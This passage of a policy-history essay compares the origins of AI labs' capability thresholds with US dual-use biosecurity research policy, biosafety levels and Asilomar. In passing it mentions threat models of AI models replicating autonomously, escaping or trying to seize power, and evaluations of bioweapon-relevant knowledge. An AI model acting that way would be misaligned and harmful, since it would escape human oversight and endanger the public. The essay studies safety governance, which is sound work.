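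A narrow review of this kind seems worth trying for the few models most likely to help someone design a pandemic virus, but it would miss some, and people would copy others before anyone recognized the danger. Checks would still be necessary when a design is turned into a physical object. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who signed an open letter, reported by Nextgov, calling on lawmakers to require screening and record-keeping for online orders of synthetic DNA. A company that makes DNA can check an order against known dangerous sequences without knowing which model, if any, the customer used. It would have more trouble catching a sequence that a model had designed to look unlike any of the known ones.

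## The evidence for descent and for independent invention

By 2025, biologists were openly adapting DURC categories to test AI models, but AI developers had written their first capability triggers two years earlier. The best evidence about where those triggers came from is what their authors wrote, read and discussed before September 2023, when Anthropic's first policy took effect.

### Acknowledged debts

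Anthropic credited ARC Evals with the general approach of its 2023 policy and acknowledged modeling its levels loosely on biosafety levels. Using biosafety levels as a model is not borrowing from DURC policy. The US manual that defines them dates from 1984, according to the survey by Hadshar (2023), 28 years before the first DURC policy, so Anthropic's staff could have learned about them without knowing of DURC.

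In a footnote, Anthropic explained that "ASL-3" strictly means a set of safeguards, just as "BSL-3" means a set of laboratory precautions, and that calling a model "ASL-3" is informal shorthand for saying it needs those safeguards. Anthropic therefore took from biosafety levels a way to name and stack sets of precautions. It could not have taken its capability thresholds from them, because biosafety levels have nothing to do with whether a model can give advice on weapons or copy itself to another computer.

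ARC Evals is a more likely source for the thresholds. Its leader, Beth Barnes, explained its plan in the talk *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* (Barnes, 2023) in early 2023, when text-davinci-003 was still among the most capable public models. Barnes said developers might build a model that could cause a global catastrophe because they wrongly thought it was safe, or because they knew it was risky but expected a competitor to do something worse. A good test could correct the mistake, and it could also ease the competitive pressure if developers agreed in advance on the safeguards they would adopt once a model showed a dangerous ability. To design the tests, evaluators would imagine how the next generation of models might cause a disaster and work out which abilities that would take.

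This is a nearly complete argument for a capability trigger, and no step depends on biology. Barnes mentioned gene editing, genetically modified organisms and nuclear energy only as fields that regulation had greatly affected, and she questioned whether the effect had been good. This kind of evidence best supports independent invention, although people often present an idea as entirely their own reasoning when they partly picked it up elsewhere.

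Another early outline, *Safety standards*, posted on the forum LessWrong, divides a rule for AI into a "triggering condition" and a set of obligations. In its example, a developer whose system can replicate autonomously must spend at least 5 percent of the training cost on security audits before deploying the system. The author compared the proposed regulator to the Food and Drug Administration, which requires safety tests before companies can sell many drugs, and named the regulator after the International Atomic Energy Agency.

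The same author could not tell which of the ideas were new, because most of the discussion had not been public. People may therefore have discussed DURC policy in private. Still, these early documents freely name their precedents, and none of them mentions DURC. This is moderate evidence that the ideas did not draw heavily on DURC policy, and strong evidence that Anthropic borrowed something from biosafety levels.

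### Shared wording

The biological policies of 2012 and 2026 share long passages of nearly identical text. The AI thresholds share no such passages with either policy. In 2023, for instance, Anthropic wrote of raising the risk of catastrophe by "proliferating capabilities, lowering costs, or enabling new methods of attack", which resembles no DURC category.

The two kinds of policy overlap somewhat in substance. The NSABB had told DURC reviewers to consider how much skill it would take to misuse a result, as one of several factors in judging a project that had already matched a category. AI developers made the user's lack of skill part of the threshold itself. Anyone worried about a chatbot that gives expert advice would probably think of unskilled users, since experts need the advice least.

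OpenAI's 2023 framework contains a small trace of biological regulation. A model could reach "critical" by completing the production of a "regulated or novel" threat without human help. "Regulated" presumably refers to agents under legal control, so whoever wrote the sentence probably knew something about lists of such agents. But that knowledge could have come from the select agent regulations or export controls rather than from policies on dual-use research.

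The most visible shared term is "dual-use", which Anthropic applied to AI systems in general in 2023. As Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out, export-control law already used the term for goods with both civilian and military applications, so its use in AI is poor evidence of a link to DURC.

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI defines a dual-use foundation model in terms of a "serious risk" to "national economic security, national public health or safety" (quoted in Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024, *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*). The DURC definition refers instead to a "significant threat". The drafters of the order probably copied the phrase beginning "national economic security" from earlier legislation rather than from DURC policy, since Congress had used the same words in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001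 to define critical infrastructure.

When people do adapt the DURC categories to AI, the borrowing is obvious. Grinbaum and Adomaitis printed the NSABB's seven categories beside their own versions. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) likewise matches the government's categories of dual-use research with abilities that AI models might acquire. Pannu and colleagues proposed bringing DURC experience into AI testing, which suggests that they did not think AI developers had already done so.

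They also examined the companies' thresholds and wrote that the language of OpenAI's "begins to move toward" an evaluation of biological capabilities. Anthropic's threshold for its Claude 3 models compared accuracy on advanced questions with the accuracy achieved using Google alone. They thought this threshold was solely about developing bioweapons, not about specific capabilities. They were specialists who knew the DURC categories well, and they did not recognize those categories in either policy.

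AI companies now use some of the biologists' vocabulary. In September 2026, Anthropic described a researcher who had asked Claude for help with a grant proposal to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and more dangerous, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Both changes are on the DURC list. But Anthropic's description came three years after the first thresholds, and any virologist would use the same terms.

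The wording is therefore strong evidence that nobody copied the DURC categories into the early AI policies. It is much weaker evidence that nobody borrowed the general idea of a trigger, which someone could have heard in conversation and put in their own words.

### People who worked in both fields

The best-documented link is Gryphon Scientific, which assessed gain-of-function research for NIH. Casagrande (2023) told a Senate forum that December, in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, that his company had worked with AI developers since February. Anthropic had approached the company first, wanting specialists to test its models for dangerous biological knowledge.

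Gryphon's staff wrote several dozen questions covering each stage of making and using a biological weapon. Because a language model may answer differently each time, they asked every question at least ten times. The models often made mistakes but could answer almost all the questions correctly at least some of the time. In a larger test, the staff asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times of versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier, and these did significantly worse. Casagrande inferred that the next generation would make fewer mistakes, which is a good reason for a developer to act before a model reaches a threshold.

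Gryphon also held workshops for Anthropic with more than 20 biosecurity experts, who described the kinds of misuse that Anthropic's models should not assist. One was reconstructing information redacted from a sensitive scientific document. Redaction was the most disputed safeguard in DURC policy, so at least one concern from that debate reached Anthropic.

Nearly all the work Casagrande describes in detail concerns tests, experiments and misuse scenarios. His general list of Gryphon's work includes "the development of biosecurity policies for LLMs", which might have included advice on thresholds. But he did not claim to have designed Anthropic's trigger, although he had good reason to tell senators about any important contribution.

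In 2023 Gryphon worked with the RAND Corporation on an experiment that compared teams using a language model with teams using only the internet. Like the gain-of-function assessment, the experiment measured added risk against a baseline, as AI thresholds do. Gryphon may have reinforced this practice at Anthropic, but comparison with a control group is too common to be evidence of borrowing.

Sebastian Farquhar is a less obvious link. He was the second author of the May 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues that proposed testing models for extreme risks. During the funding pause, he had co-written a paper on gain-of-function policy, *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016), which warned that even a very low chance of an accident with a potential pandemic pathogen could be unacceptable. By 2024 he was at Google DeepMind, where he contributed to *Holistic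 Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024).

Farquhar therefore knew the biological debate before he helped write one of the main papers behind capability testing. That may explain why the 2023 paper compares deliberately training a dangerous model with gain-of-function research. But he and his coauthors had earlier wanted to put a price on the risk that gain-of-function research imposed on other people. This approach does not need a threshold, because the price can rise gradually with the danger.

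Holden Karnofsky is the closest link between DURC policy and if-then commitments. He advised ARC Evals, according to METR, and Hadshar wrote her July 2023 survey, which lists the DURC policies, for him. Before asking for such studies, he had talked to several people, including Casagrande, about which standards would be worth examining.

Karnofsky thus had a good opportunity to learn from DURC policy. But his request for the studies already included a sample rule, under which a developer would test its model for a dangerous ability and, if it found one, hold the model back until it had added safeguards. He had the basic form of the rule before he received the survey, which in any case left out the seven DURC categories.

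If Hadshar's survey influenced Karnofsky, it may have served partly as a warning, since she criticized agent lists and named the DURC policies among those with a conflict of interest. Her survey was also only one of several dozen case studies. In *Case studies on social-welfare-based standards in various industries*, Karnofsky (2024) recalled the studies as informative and helpful, and explained that he had wanted general context for work on AI standards. He had not yet written up his reflections, so his recollection does not show which studies mattered to him.

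Other specialists have helped AI companies find dangers in their models. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who tests chatbots for harmful advice, has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). David Relman, an early critic of biosafety committees, tested a chatbot for a major AI company and found its answers chilling (Newser's *On This AI Front, 'Very Large Potential for Destruction'* (2026)). A National Academies panel he cochaired warned policymakers in 2006 about the limits of any threat list based on named agents, according to Pannu and colleagues.

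By August 2024, Casagrande, one of these specialists, had also briefed White House staff on how chatbots might help people make dangerous viruses, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024).

These links are strong evidence that biosecurity specialists shaped the tests and the picture of the threat, but weak evidence about the design of the trigger. None of these people claims to have taken the design from DURC policy, and Barnes was already describing conditional safeguards at about the time Gryphon began its work.

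### Shared structure

DURC policy and AI frameworks share some features that any careful rule-maker would probably arrive at, such as naming the dangers in advance and letting other work continue. Drug regulators had long required tests before sale, and *Safety standards* was written with drug regulation in mind.

Similar problems can also lead people to solutions that match in specific ways. Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *We've Been Here Before*, describe how the physicist Leo Szilard tried in 1939 to stop colleagues from publishing results on nuclear fission. When some refused, he suggested that journals record who had submitted a discovery but hold back some papers until they were safe to print. The NSABB's first advice on the bird flu papers was a little like this, but its members need not have copied Szilard.

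A comparison with both biological systems is more useful than one with DURC alone.

| Feature | DURC policies of 2012 and 2014 | Biosafety levels | Anthropic's 2023 policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thing classified | A research project. | Laboratory work with an organism. | An AI model. |
| Main danger | Someone misuses the results. | Staff become infected or the organism escapes. | Someone misuses the model, or it acts and spreads on its own. |
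| Forecast or measurement | Mostly a forecast of the result. | Known hazards of the organism and the planned procedures. | Mostly tests of an existing model, with a margin for future improvement. |
| Agent list | 15 agents and toxins. | Recommended levels for particular organisms, which local staff can adjust. | None. |
| Safeguards | Negotiated for each project after a review. | Set in advance for each of four levels. | Set in advance for each level, once Anthropic has defined it. |
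| Who decides | The institution and the funding agency. | The institution. | Anthropic. |
| Enforcement | Possible loss of federal funding. | Advisory, though some grants require compliance. | A voluntary promise. |

Anthropic's policy resembles DURC policy mainly in its concern with misuse. It is closer to biosafety levels in its preset safeguards, local decisions and lack of legal force. The numbered levels and the word "containment" are fairly distinctive. Anthropic used "containment measures" largely for protecting a model against theft, which most software companies would call security. The word also suits a model that might escape, so it could have had more than one source.

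Anthropic's policy has none of the peculiarities of DURC policy, such as the pairing of drug resistance with evading detection or the exception for immunity research with a clinical justification. It does share a peculiarity with earlier writing about AI, the 1 percent rule, which counts abilities that someone could cheaply bring out of a trained model. *Safety standards* also counted any ability that a person could bring out on a certain budget, and Barnes tested whether a model could replicate itself after further training.

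A DURC committee would have little use for such a rule. If shared peculiarities are the best sign of borrowing, Anthropic seems to have borrowed its thresholds from AI evaluation work and its levels from laboratory safety.

OpenAI's framework has a different structure again. Its grades are "low", "medium", "high" and "critical", the same four names computer security specialists use to rate the severity of software flaws. These are common words, so the match is only weak evidence of a connection, but it is closer than anything in DURC policy.

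### Asilomar as a model for AI

AI researchers have also looked to the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA at Asilomar. In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, published a case study of the conference, which Hadshar later used in her survey. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, held an invitation-only meeting on AI at the same conference center. The meeting produced 23 voluntary principles for AI research and development, which the institute cited in March 2023 when it called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

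This history might explain some of the resemblance between the biological and AI rules. The Fink committee based its proposed reviews on the NIH Guidelines that followed Asilomar. If AI developers also learned from Asilomar, their triggers and DURC policy could share an ancestor without one descending from the other.

The 2017 principles do not look much like a trigger. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) describes many of them as vague and inconsistent. The 2023 letter did set a definite limit, but it was based on one existing model's overall power, not a dangerous ability. Anthropic's promise to pause also differed from the 1974 request by biologists that everyone stop certain experiments until there were rules. Anthropic already had rules and would stop only if its own safeguards fell behind its models.

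Blue and Hogan's main objection is that Asilomar-style meetings let the people who develop a technology, and may profit from it, decide which risks count. Paul Berg, who organized the 1975 conference, thought it had succeeded because it concentrated on plausible risks that technical experts could deal with. His critics see that narrow focus as the problem. At a follow-up meeting 25 years later, participants agreed that the original approach no longer suited biotechnology, partly because commercial interests had become so strong. That concern applies at least as well to AI companies that write and judge their own thresholds.

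Historians also doubt that scientists at Asilomar governed themselves as successfully as people often suppose. Aidinoff and Kaiser call the scientists' self-policing a small part of a much larger process. In June 1976, on the evening officials announced the NIH guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on the research at Harvard and MIT. A local review board then met twice a week through the fall, under threat of a complete ban if it could not agree on rules the city council would accept.

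In February 1977 the Cambridge city council unanimously adopted rules stricter than NIH's, including regular site inspections. Other cities held similar debates, and Cambridge later became a center of the biotechnology industry. So Asilomar is a poor argument for leaving AI rules to AI companies. Aidinoff and Kaiser also warn against relying on any single historical analogy, and the same caution applies to tracing a policy to a single source.

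### Four accounts of the origin

One argument that AI triggers descend from DURC policy is that both follow a similar sequence of steps. A reviewer looks for a named danger, judges how serious it is, adds safeguards and usually lets the work go ahead. Several people close to the early AI policies also knew the biological debates, and ideas can pass between such people without being cited. This evidence is still thin. A single early draft or email showing that someone worked from DURC policy when writing an AI trigger would strengthen it greatly. Dated drafts of a complete trigger, written before its authors had any contact with that policy, would refute the claim. Barnes's talk comes close to this for ARC Evals, but it doesn't show what she had read.

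Anthropic's acknowledgment establishes that it borrowed something from biosafety levels, but not how much. If internal drafts showed that Anthropic had worked out all its levels before noticing the resemblance, it would have borrowed little more than the name. The comparison evidently appealed to others interested in AI safety. *Biosafety Regulations (BMBL) and their relevance for AI*, a forum report by a self-described nonexpert, recommended the laboratory manual as a model for AI regulation. But neither OpenAI's four grades nor Google DeepMind's separate thresholds follow the four laboratory levels, so borrowing from biosafety does not explain capability triggers in general.

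A broader claim is that biosecurity specialists influenced the AI rules through personal contact. This is certainly true in a loose sense, and hardly any evidence could refute it. Asking which parts they influenced is more informative. Casagrande's statement establishes that they helped write the biological tests. They had less to do with making Anthropic worry about biology, since the company approached Gryphon and presumably had the concern already. It is unclear whether they helped set the thresholds. Contracts or meeting notes could rule this out by showing that Anthropic consulted them only after writing its thresholds.

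The case for independent invention rests mainly on ARC Evals. Barnes derived conditional safeguards from an argument about AI, and her team first tested for autonomous replication, which no DURC category resembles. She left biological weapons to other researchers because her team lacked the capacity. In the interview *Crash Testing GPT-4*, she discussed the team's focus on models that might try to seize power on their own. If she had copied DURC policy, which addresses the misuse of biological research, it would be odd for her to leave out both misuse and biology.

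Barnes and her colleagues could have invented the trigger independently even if they knew about regulation in other fields. Private notes from 2022 or early 2023 could refute this account if they showed that Barnes, Christiano or Karnofsky took the idea from those policies. Such notes may exist, because much of the early discussion was private.
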